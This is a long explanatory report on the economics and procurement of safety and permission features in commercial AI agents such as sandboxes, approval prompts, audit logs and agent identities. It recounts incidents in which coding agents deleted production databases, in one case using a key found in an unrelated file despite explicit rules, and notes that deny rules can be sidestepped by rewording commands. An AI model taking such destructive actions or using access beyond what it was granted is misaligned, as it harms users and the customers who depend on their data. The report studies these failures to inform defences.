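# Market incentives for safety and permission features in commercial AI agent products

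## What the safety features of AI agents are, and who chooses them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, to reach a goal a person has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and goes on to the next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as running until the task is finished or the agent needs a person's input. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software on the user's computer; Perplexity's Comet, which operates a web browser; and HubSpot's Breeze, which works through a company's sales and marketing records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such products. It counts a product as an agent only if it can make consequential decisions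 without constant input, pursue a broad goal through at least three actions of its own, change things outside itself, and handle instructions that leave details open.

An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone follows it. Vendors, the companies that sell agents or tools for controlling them, therefore add operational safety features around the model. Some stop a harmful action before it happens, some limit the damage, and some only record what the agent did. Customers decide whether to pay for these features, and users can switch many of them off.

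### An agent that tidies too much

Suppose an employee of a small software company asks an agent to tidy up the old files in a project folder. The agent finds settings there for some cloud servers that look abandoned. It includes the servers in the cleanup and proposes a command that would delete them, including one that runs the production database, the live copy of the customers' records.

The example is invented, but something similar happened in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, an engineer, Grigorev, describes asking Claude Code to remove duplicate cloud resources. Terraform, a tool for creating and removing servers, had created the duplicates because his new laptop lacked the file listing what was already running. He then gave the agent an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked an older list that included his live course platform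 and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the database, with two and a half years of students' coursework, and its automatic backups.

### Before the command runs

Every agent product has a permission model, a set of rules for which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. The most visible part is the approval prompt, a message that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for a command shows the command's text and a short description. The user can answer yes or no, and many prompts also let the user approve similar commands in future. The employee in the example would see the delete command before it ran and could prevent the harm by refusing it.

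That assumes the employee knows what the servers are for. Grigorev saw the agent announce that it would use the destroy command. He let it go ahead because Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform seemed logical to him. He would probably have approved the command if the agent had asked him to.

An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without an approval prompt. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command in Claude Code usually creates one, which then applies to later sessions in the same project. Allow rules don't prevent harm themselves, but at best they spare people some routine prompts so that the remaining ones get more attention. The danger is that a rule can cover too much. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule that approves anything run through a certain helper program also approves a command to delete the whole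 folder if the agent runs it through that program. If the employee had once approved every command of the company's cloud tool, the agent would delete the database without asking.

The same permission model has deny rules, which prevent harm and override allow rules. But they match the text of a command, so a rule against commands beginning "git push" (which uploads code) misses the same operation written with an extra option between "git" and "push".

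An automated permission check uses a second AI model or program, instead of a person, to allow or block each action. Anthropic says the actions its check blocks by default include Terraform's destroy command, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the removal of data stores that the agent did not create in that session and the user did not name. The employee's request to "tidy up" would not count as permission, because the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. So the check should block the deletion and give the agent the reason, and the agent can continue tidying. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval prompts return. Anthropic warns that this mode "does not guarantee safety", though recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in it. If the check wrongly allows a command, the person may never see a prompt.

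Users can also choose a bypass mode, which skips approval prompts. Claude Code's version also turns off the automated check and keeps only a few safeguards, such as deny rules and a prompt before some deletions of whole system folders. On first use, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. The command in the example would run at once unless a deny rule matched it.

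Administrator controls are settings by which an organization fixes permissions and defaults for all its users. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* includes a sample file of about ten lines that stops Claude Code from reading certain files of secrets, turns off bypass mode and makes the agent ignore permission rules that employees have written for themselves. Administrators set these controls well before the agent issues a command, and the settings determine which other safety features are on at that point. For example, a company could forbid destructive cloud commands on every machine, so that an employee could not approve one by mistake. Whether a control prevents harm or only limits it depends on the feature the administrator has fixed. Some controls also don't cover every product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, does not fetch settings from the company's web console,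 so a policy set only there does not apply to it.

### While it runs, and afterwards

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. A harmful command may still start, but the sandbox limits the damage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses, and the operating system enforces both restrictions. In the example, the delete command could not contact the cloud provider, so the database would survive unless somebody had already approved the provider's address for another job. The old files would be exposed either way, because the agent needs to change them to do what the employee asked.

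This sandbox covers commands but not the product's built-in tools for editing files. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, the product by default shows a warning and continues without the sandbox. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 products in the index.

An agent identity is an account with its own credentials, separate from those of the person the agent works for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to tell agents from people and link each agent to the user it acts for. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) recommends that each agent's credentials expire and match its specific task. Such an identity limits harm. For example, if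 the tidying agent's account may delete files but not databases, the cloud provider refuses a command to delete a database, even if the employee has approved it. If the agent uses the employee's key instead, the request looks to the provider like an ordinary one from the employee.

Credentials left where an agent can find them undermine these safety features. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that turned out to hold live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's explanation that the key carried broad permissions, the cloud provider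 asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Giving the agent its own identity with narrow permissions would have helped only if it could not also get a more powerful key.

Stop buttons let a person halt an agent in the middle of a task, which limits harm when damage builds up in steps. Earlier on the night of the deletion, Grigorev noticed that the agent was creating far too many servers and cancelled the command, though some already existed. A stop button is of little use against a single delete command once it has gone out. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to pause or stop them, and some business platforms can only stop all of a customer's agents at once.

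After the deletion, the audit log remains, a record of who or what did which action and when, kept for later review. A good log would include the exact command, the time, and the approval or allow rule that let it through. This helps the company assign responsibility and write a better rule, but it does not bring the data back. Grigorev could see an entry in his cloud provider's event log for the previous night's backup, but the backup would not open. The provider's staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. PocketOS's provider, Railway, also reports that it restored the data. In both cases, the data came from backups held outside the agent product.

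Logs vary between products. Ten of the 30 products in the index show detailed traces of the agent's actions, while 12 offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. How to make such records tamper-proof and tie them to a person's authorization is still an open question, according to Booth and colleagues. If the agent used an employee's key, the log may show the employee's name instead of the agent's. The agent's own explanation is not a substitute for a log. When its owner asked what had happened, the PocketOS agent produced a fluent confession, but a model can generate such text whether or not it is accurate.

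### Safety trained into the model

All these features sit outside the model. Many belong to what engineers call the harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as the software and configuration through which a model receives information, uses tools and produces effects in the world. Training, by contrast, changes what the model itself is likely to propose. Anthropic puts its models in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause and ask. The company reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A model with this training might ask the employee whether the servers were still in use before any other feature had to intervene.

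An agent might also act without asking. Training and written instructions make a behaviour more likely, but they don't remove the agent's ability to act. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and the agent deleted the database anyway. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep his new website's servers separate from the course platform. He rejected the advice because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and the same agent later ran the command that destroyed the course platform's servers and database. A rule that the product enforces holds whatever the model proposes, provided that the rule matches the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for a check at the moment of each action for this reason, and also because attackers can hide instructions in the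 emails or web pages an agent reads.

The distinction between external controls and a model's judgment is less clear for automated permission checks. These checks run outside the agent's model and can block its actions, but a check that is itself an AI model can also misjudge them.

### The people involved

The vendor decides which features exist and how they are set by default. Several vendors may be involved. PocketOS, for example, used Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's model and accessed Railway's cloud. A company pays for the agent its employees use, and its security staff, if it has any, set the administrator controls. The employees answer the approval prompts, save the allow rules and put up with the interruptions. An individual subscriber pays for the agent, chooses its settings and answers its prompts. Outsiders, such as the buying company's customers, may not know that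 an agent is involved.

How much the vendor decides depends on the type of product. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to come with limits built in, while platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer safeguards that customers can choose to use. Seven of the 13 business products in the index describe ways to set up safeguards but do not describe a sandbox.

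Who chooses an agent's safety settings also depends on how the company adopted it. In a purchasing review, a company makes security, legal and compliance checks before it buys software. Security staff can ask about sandboxes and audit logs, and turn off bypass mode before anyone logs in. In self-serve adoption, a person or team signs up directly without such a review, and the vendor's defaults apply until a user changes them. Claude Code starts most customers with the automated check, but organizations using its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start with approval prompts. Both kinds of adoption can happen in the same company. PwC's list of risks includes employees creating unapproved agents to get around oversight, and a company's administrator controls may never reach a personal subscription on a private laptop.

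In the file-tidying example, the employee who approves the command saves a minute, the employer pays for the agent and the repairs, and the customers lose their records. Grigorev chose the agent and its settings and accepted the blame, but the coursework belonged to his students. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane reported that car-rental firms lost reservations and that some could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a car. Those drivers had no say in which agent PocketOS used or what the agent could delete.

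## Who bears the cost of an agent's mistake: the economic theory

The trouble that the PocketOS deletion caused drivers is an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no part in a decision. Externalities affect the market for safety features because a customer deciding whether to buy one has little financial reason to count other people's losses.

### A rule for taking a safety feature

A customer gains from a safety feature when the customer's share of the expected loss it prevents is larger than the feature's price plus the inconvenience of using it. The expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost.

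Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and a feature that halves the chance saves $5,000. A customer who bears the whole loss should buy the feature at $4,000 a year. If half the loss falls on other people, the customer saves only $2,500 and won't buy it, even though the purchase would leave the customer and those people $1,000 a year better off in total. At that price, the customer buys the feature only if it bears more than 80% of the loss.

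Harm to outsiders doesn't always change the decision. If the same feature cost $1,500, the customer would buy it to protect itself, which would also protect outsiders. The market can therefore supply cheap protection even if nobody thinks about outsiders. At $6,000, the feature would cost more than it saved everyone. The customer makes the wrong choice for society only when the feature costs between $2,500 and $5,000.

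The inconvenience of a free safety feature can outweigh its benefit. If approval prompts take five minutes a week from each of ten employees whose time costs $60 an hour, the company loses $2,500 of staff time over 50 working weeks. That cancels the benefit to a customer who bears half the loss from the agent's mistakes.

The rule also depends on what the customer believes. The separate servers that Grigorev turned down would have cost at most $120 a year. If he had believed that an accident had a 2% chance of happening each year and that the servers would prevent it, they would have been worth buying for any loss above $6,000. A customer who thinks an accident is practically impossible will pay almost nothing to prevent it, even if they would bear the whole loss. Customers who cannot tell whether a feature works have a further reason to pay less for it.

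### What a company spends to protect itself

Ross Anderson started security economics as a field in 2001, according to CyBOK's *Security Economics KG v1.0.0*, a reference guide. A year later, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection. L is the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that an attack happens at all, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to S(z, v), and the company's net benefit is:

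[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending on protection until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no finite amount makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) restates the model for managers, using an invented appliance maker. A breach of one of its databases would cost $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. The first million dollars of protection cuts that loss by $10 million, the second by about $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. The company stops there, having spent a fifth of the original expected loss.

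Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of the function S, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. One family divides the chance of a breach by (1 + αz) raised to a power of at least one, where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If the power is exactly one, the limit falls to 25%. With a potential loss of $400,000, an α of 0.00001 and a breach that is certain without protection, the company should spend $100,000. If the chance of a breach without protection is only one half, it should spend about $41,400, or 21% of the smaller expected loss.

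The $4,000 feature is worth buying for a customer who bears the whole $10,000 expected loss, even though it costs 40% of that loss, which is above this limit. The limit doesn't apply because Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy protection in any amount, with no fixed costs, whereas the feature is all or nothing. If the customer could buy any amount of the feature, and the benefits followed the family of functions just described with a power of one, the customer would spend about $2,320, or 23% of the expected loss.

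The same calculation shows how strongly an externality can reduce spending. If half the loss falls on outsiders, the customer spends only about $470, four fifths less than if it bore the whole loss. This is because the first dollars spent still save the customer more than they cost, but most of the later ones no longer do. A customer who bears 40% of the loss or less spends nothing.

In the other family of functions, very vulnerable information is too expensive to protect. With the same α and potential loss as before, the company spends nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. A company might therefore save money by protecting a moderately exposed agent and leaving its most exposed one as it is. It could also decide not to run the most exposed agent, an option the model leaves out.

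The 37% limit should not be read as a budget for agent safety, because Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat and a company that cares only about average outcomes, and they exclude catastrophic losses. A company may well want to spend more if an accident could bankrupt it. The limit also has mathematical exceptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that meet all the original assumptions but justify spending almost half the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition, about how smoothly the benefits change, brings the figure close to 100%. Willemson started from cases in which a fixed sum removes a threat completely. Some agent controls work this way, such as deleting a database key from the agent's computer, which closes off that route to the database.

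These calculations count only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later extension that adds the costs to other organizations and individuals, so the limit is higher for society than for the company. The appliance maker in the paper's example counts lost sales and successful lawsuits, so harm to outsiders affects its budget only if they sue successfully or stop buying.

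### A provider and its competing customers

An agent's safety usually depends on spending by several companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot, and the chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies then suffer the damage to their reputation or pay the penalty, while the provider bears no direct cost. Events happen in this order:

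1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards. In the last step, a firm with lower costs per sale sells more and earns more. Accidents are one of those costs, and training reduces them, with each further example of safe behaviour helping less than the one before. In the third step, the firm therefore adds training until another example would cost more than it saves. The level at which it stops, counted in training examples, is:

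k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- b is the cost of accidents per unit sold before any extra training, counting only the part that training can remove.
- β describes how quickly accidents fall as the number of examples grows.
- A is the profit that the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one dollar. It depends on the size of the market, the number of firms and how similar their products are.
- λ is the cost of one more training example.

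When β is 1, k_m is the square root of bA/λ. Suppose b is 10 cents, A is 1,000,000 and λ, the cost of an example, is $10. Then k_m is the square root of 10,000, or 100. The model as delivered counts as one example, so the firm buys 99 more for $990, and the profit it loses to accidents falls from $100,000 to $1,000. One more example would cost $10 and save about $9.90. If accidents became four times as expensive, the firm would only double its training, to 200 examples.

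Training by the provider replaces some of the firm's own. If the firm wants training worth 100 examples and the provider's work is worth 60, the firm adds 40. If the provider's work is worth 150, the firm adds none. The provider's data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data, but all the firms benefit from it.

### Too much from the firms, too little from the provider

A travel agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more trips, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts all of the new business as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers only switch firms. The rivals spend on training for the same reason, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit.

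The size of the difference depends on the market. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms, with β set to 1 and the firms' own choice scaled to 100. Product similarity, γ, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Training level that is best for: | Products fairly similar (γ = 0.5) | Products very similar (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, given what its rivals do | 100 | 100 |
| The industry's total profit | 65 | 52 |
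| Profit plus consumers' benefit from the products | 104 | 92 |
| The same, minus direct harm to consumers | 139 | 125 |

The third row shows Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. By that measure, firms with very similar products train their models slightly too much. An appendix adds the harm that firms do not already pay for through fines. The last row shows the result if this harm is as large as the firms' own accident costs and training can remove all of it. In that case, the firms in both columns train too little. The finding that competition produces too much safety depends heavily on who bears the losses.

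Counting harm to consumers can also be a reason for less training. Training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more, and more use brings more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. Tsoy finds that the case for extra training is strongest when training can remove most of the harm.

Adding competitors can reduce safety. When γ is 0.5, increasing the number of firms from five to ten in a market of the same size lowers each firm's safety level from 100 to about 81. Each firm sells less, so it saves less by making each sale safer.

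The provider pays for its training before it negotiates fees with the firms. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it, but bargaining divides the gain between them. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay a subscription, the provider gets half the benefit and bears the whole cost of its training. It gets less if the firms pay for each unit of text the model processes, because such fees raise the firms' costs and reduce their sales.

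The shortfall can be large. Suppose 100 of the provider's examples are worth only ten of a firm's own, and 400 are worth 20, because they transfer imperfectly to the firm's tasks. With a subscription and equal bargaining power, the provider uses a quarter as many examples as would maximize joint profit, as long as the firms still do some training themselves. The firms would gain if they all paid for more, but each negotiates its own fee, and none has a reason to pay for training that also helps its rivals.

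In this case, the final product is no less safe because the firms make up the difference, but it costs more than it needs to because each firm separately does training that the provider could have done once for all of them. If there are enough customers, however, the provider may earn so much from a safer model that it trains the model more than the firms would choose to. The provider's decision then sets the final level of safety, and if it trains too little, the product can be less safe.

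Tsoy finds that dividing the existing liability for accidents between the provider and firms changes neither the amount of training nor anyone's profit. The provider raises its fees to cover its share. This result assumes that the two sides can bargain over the firm's training as well as the fee. Adding new liability can increase training, but it also reduces the profits that pay for that training.

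### When a weak rule lowers safety

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer. If the minimum is too strict, firms may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a less reassuring result. In their model, a developer of general-purpose AI brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each one's cost rises with the square of the improvement they make, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

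In the simplest version, all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level it already meets. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist, so the product ends up slightly less safe than before. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005, which is still better than giving up the product. Without the law, the developer would not have gained by skipping safety work, because the specialist would have raised the untreated product only to 0.25.

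Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this version of the model, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, at least one possible requirement on the specialist alone would backfire. Requirements on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would like this outcome, but without a law neither can rely on the other to do its part.

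The two models differ in how the downstream company responds. In Tsoy's model, firms have a target and fill whatever gap the provider leaves, so a low minimum gives the provider no new chance to save money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist normally adds the same improvement to whatever it receives, and it compensates for a careless developer only when the legal minimum forces it to.

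It is unclear which response is more typical of companies that use agents. If a law required only customers to keep audit logs, a vendor might leave logging out of its standard product. A customer with a good security team would probably fill the gap, as Tsoy's firms do, but a small company might do only what the law required.

### From safety training to permission features

One difference between permission features and the safety training Tsoy writes about is how their costs arise. In Tsoy's model, each additional training example costs about the same, but most of the cost of a sandbox comes from building it. If development costs $1 million, that is $1,000 per customer for a vendor with a thousand customers and $1 per customer for a vendor with a million. A large vendor can therefore include a sandbox for very little per customer, while a small one may find it too expensive. Gordon and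 Loeb's limit does not cover spending of this kind either, because it assumes no fixed costs.

The benefits of a widely used feature resemble those of the provider's training. One vendor pays for a sandbox, for example, and all its customers can use it. The vendor has good reason to build it if it can collect part of the benefit from many of them. It has less reason to consider the savings of people who are not its customers, such as PocketOS's drivers.

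A larger difference is that permission features can be inconvenient. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes the AI model less useful, but approval prompts interrupt work, and a sandbox can block a connection that the agent needs. Training also stays in place once the firm has paid for it, whereas an employee may be able to weaken a permission feature by saving a broad allow rule or turning on bypass mode. A company can therefore pay for a permission feature and get little protection from it, which cannot happen in Tsoy's model.

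Neither Tsoy nor Gordon and Loeb cover catastrophic risks. Tsoy concentrates on lower-impact errors and assumes that the cost of insufficient training is small compared with the firms' margins. Deleting a production database may not fit that description, at least for a small company. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so the further a loss exceeds its assets, the smaller the share it bears. If a start-up with $200,000 in assets causes the $500,000 loss from the earlier example, at least $300,000 of it falls on others or goes uncompensated. Halving the 2% risk is then worth only $2,000 a year to the start-up, even if it is legally liable for the whole loss.

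The theory is therefore more useful for showing which way incentives push than for predicting how much protection customers will buy. It gives good reason to expect vendors to supply cheap features that mainly protect paying customers, but much less reason to expect costly or inconvenient features that mainly protect other people, or protection against rare accidents too large for the vendor to pay for.

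### When one party pays and another benefits

Economists speak of split incentives when one party bears the burden of a measure and another gets the benefit. This can happen among the parties that operate an agent, even if no outsider is involved. Inside a company, the employee has to deal with the approval prompts, while most of the loss they prevent would have fallen on the employer.

Authorization checks, which decide whether an agent may carry out a particular action, involve more parties. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers: the people whose requests or data start the work, the organization that sets up the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and the service that carries out the action. The organization issues the agent's credentials, but the service may be the last place where anyone can stop a harmful request. Agents don't bear the expense or delay of a check, so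 these fall on the organization, the service or the people who have to wait.

A cloud provider could ask for confirmation before deleting a customer's storage, which PocketOS's founder said Railway had not done. The provider would have to build the check, and every customer would have to put up with it. Most of the benefit would go to the few customers whose agents or employees made a mistake, and to the people who depended on their data. The provider would also benefit if the check kept customers from leaving or saved its staff from recovering lost files. But the provider has no direct reason to consider the full loss the check would prevent.

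Action receipts divide the costs and benefits even more sharply. Normally the agent, or the company running it, keeps the log of what the agent did, so a faulty or hijacked agent can omit or falsify entries. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent calls should write the record instead. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a file, the provider records the type of action, the time and the result. It signs this receipt with a key the agent does not have, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log designed to reveal any later change. The owner can then check the receipts without trusting the agent.

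The receipts take little computing time. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The service would also have to add the system to its software, look after its signing keys and send the receipts to the log.

Almost all the benefit of receipts goes to the agent's owner. By the adoption rule, a service should refuse even a very cheap feature if its own share of the prevented loss is close to zero. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no legal, commercial or customer pressure on services to issue receipts.

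In principle, the owner could pay the services to issue receipts. But an agent may use dozens of services, and the owner would need an agreement with each. The first few agreements would be of little use, because receipts from two services out of fifty would leave most of the agent's work unrecorded. Even if every service agreed, actions that don't involve a service would produce no receipts, and a dishonest service could sign a false one.

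Figuera suggests three ways the incentives could change. Regulators could require receipts. The EU's AI Act already calls for automatic logging in high-risk systems, and the European Commission could specify a format. Payment systems for agents could pay only services that issue receipts. Or services that issue receipts could charge more, if enough owners valued the receipts. The last two changes would give the service a share of the benefit. A receipt costs so little to produce that a very small payment would cover the running costs, but the service would still have to recover the cost of building the system.

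## How companies decide which agent controls they need

The owner of one agent can do little to make dozens of services issue receipts. A company about to buy an agent has more power, because it can withhold payment until the vendor supplies the controls it wants. Large companies make these demands during the purchasing review, where different people can object at different stages.

### From the request to the renewal

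Suppose the finance department of a wholesaler with 2,000 employees wants an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent would read customers' accounts, send reminders and agree new payment dates.

The process starts with the department's request, which some companies use to decide how strict the later steps will be. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held with 154 executives at 128 organizations. The bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort proposed uses of AI by whether they involve personal data, run live or in batches, and require a person in the loop. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls. The invoice agent would handle personal data and write to customers live, so it would probably rank high. The company hasn't picked a vendor yet, so a missing audit log can't stop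 the sale, but the company can make a log a requirement at this step.

Security staff then send the vendor a questionnaire. For an agent, they might ask whether the log records every action and the account behind it, whether an administrator can limit the agent to certain records, and how fast the company can cut off the agent's access. This is the first step at which a missing log or permission control can end the sale, and much agent software might not pass. According to *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 40% of a sample of agent projects kept no record of security events, and only a quarter had structured or tamper-evident logs.

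The security team gains from insisting on a log because it will have to investigate if the agent threatens the wrong customer. Established vendors gain too, because a big vendor can spread the work of answering clients' questionnaires over many more sales. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of small and medium-sized Danish companies, suppliers describe long questionnaires from large clients that are similar but not identical, so each takes staff time to answer.

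A buyer's size strongly affects whether it insists on security controls. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey of 2,112 UK businesses, found that 69% of large businesses consider cyber security to a large extent when they buy software, against 22% of all businesses. Another 38% said it was not a major concern and that they buy from established companies. The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. But one medium-sized firm adopted new customer-records software even though an employee had pointed out early on that it did not support multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

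Lawyers and compliance staff look at where the data goes, which records the law requires and who answers for a mistake. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare team that relies on a contract to stop its model provider from training on medical records. In finance, a missing log may be the hardest gap to excuse in this review. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the network-security company Illumio, who says that the UK's rules for senior managers and Australia's financial regulator both call for a named person to be accountable for what AI does. That person has a strong reason to hold up the contract until there is a log showing who approved what. Formal policies may be less common than such rules suggest. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026)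 cites filings by 100 of the largest US money managers, in which 75 disclosed some use of AI and 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy, though others may have one they did not mention.

In a pilot, a few employees try the agent on real work. Permission controls matter more than logs at this stage, because the company may have no safe way to run the trial if it can't limit what the agent does. The wholesaler would want the agent to draft reminders without sending them, and security staff might refuse a product that offers only full access. In 2025, Pan and colleagues studied 20 agent projects in depth, surveyed practitioners about 86 more, and found many such arrangements. Teams started with their own employees as users, gave agents read-only access, or checked an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them to live systems. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten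 steps before a person intervened.

Once a trial is running, poor performance probably threatens the sale more than a missing control does. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, and 38% ranked core technical performance as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. These figures may understate the importance of the purchasing review, because the respondents were builders and the analysis covered only agents that had already reached a pilot or full use. The analysis would therefore miss agents that failed a security questionnaire.

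Administrators set what the agent may do before the whole finance department gets it. If a control is missing at this stage, the buyer is more likely to reduce its order than to cancel it. If the wholesaler can't cap the payment terms the agent offers, for example, it might let ten people use the agent instead of a hundred. According to Markovic, AWS advises companies to start with human approval, give the agent more autonomy once it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing that autonomy again. A vendor whose product doesn't allow this loses the later growth in use.

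By the time a contract is up for renewal, the company has used the agent and the vendor has revenue to lose. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 17% called agent controls a significant requirement for renewing high-spend applications, and another 59% said such controls would have a strong positive influence. A missing control might therefore end the contract for about one buyer in six, while most of the others would weigh it against price and usefulness. These figures may overstate demand, because Okta sells software for managing logins and access and promotes Cross App Access, a protocol for approving and revoking agents' access. Okta also reports the combined 76% as the share of buyers influenced by that protocol, so it is unclear whether respondents were judging agent controls in general or Cross App Access.

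### Why controls can raise demand for agents

Controls can make an agent more valuable to the buyer, because security staff will approve wider access if they can limit it, trace how the agent used it, and revoke it.

Suppose the wholesaler saves $8,000 a year if the agent only drafts reminders, and another $12,000 if it may also send them and agree payment dates. Security staff estimate that this wider access would add $15,000 a year in expected losses, so they refuse it. The vendor then offers a package of permission limits, logs and a way to revoke access, which would cut the expected loss to $5,000 a year. If the package costs $3,000 a year, the company gains $4,000 a year by buying it and allowing the wider access. It would pay at most $7,000 a year, even though the package prevents $10,000 of expected loss, because it could always limit the agent to drafts instead.

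The expected loss from sending and agreeing dates has also risen, from zero to $5,000. The control makes each action safer, so the company lets the agent do more. This is worthwhile if the company bears all of the loss, but outsiders who bear part of it may end up worse off than they were with the restricted agent.

The argument also assumes that the company would refuse wider access without controls. If the wholesaler's customers bore half of the $15,000 loss, the company's share would be $7,500, less than the $12,000 it stood to save, so it would allow the wider access without any controls. In this example, security staff would insist on controls only if the company bore more than 80% of the loss.

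Vendors and analysts are optimistic that companies will give agents more access if the right controls are in place. IDC's *Agent Governance Has Now Become a Core AI Investment* (2026) argues that companies won't let agents into core systems without clear rules on identity and authorization. Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 98% of the leaders surveyed for Caylent, a cloud consultancy, would let agents change live systems on their own with the right safeguards. But respondents had to imagine those safeguards, which made it easy to say yes, and 59.5% said their organizations already ran agents autonomously in production.

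The evidence that weak controls slow companies' adoption of agents is stronger than the evidence that they stop it. In Okta's survey, 69% of respondents said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 2.5% of the companies in another survey had paused deployment over risk or governance. Both can be true, since few companies would call a month's wait for approval a pause. Controls may therefore affect how much access an agent gets more than whether a company uses agents at all.

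### Agents that skip the review

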